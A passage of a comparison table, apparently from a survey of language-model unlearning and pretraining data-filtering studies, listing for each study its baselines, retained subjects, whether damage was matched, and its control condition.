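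| RMU on WMDP (several studies) | Other unlearning methods | Yes, with large losses | In some studies | Same training on a comparable harmless subject |
| Sondej and colleagues (MUDMAN) | TAR, versions without each component | No, biology and health excluded | Yes, shared limit on damage | Random mask of the same size |
| Sondej and Yang (CIR) | GradDiff, Circuit Breakers | In the analysis of 50 runs | No, rivals had a looser limit | Random directions, equal in number |
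| Das and Roy (LOCUS) | Random modules, three other methods | Other hazardous subjects | Yes, similar target scores | Random directions of the same rank |
| Qian and colleagues (multi-step questions) | Six methods with each other | No | No | Multi-step questions about retained facts |
| Ashuach and colleagues (CRISP) | ELM, RMU | Yes | No | Results at several strengths |
| Choi and colleagues (SAUL) | Three other methods on WMDP | Retained authors in TOFU | Yes, target scores near chance | A match above the guessing level |
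| Shilov and colleagues (gradient masking) | Two data filters, unfinished models | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Yes, curves over training | Relearning by a damaged model that still holds the knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford (token filtering) | Document filtering | Biology | Yes, range of thresholds | Recalibrated output probabilities |
| Maiwald and colleagues (protein filtering) | Unfiltered models | Retained viral families | No | Repeated training runs |
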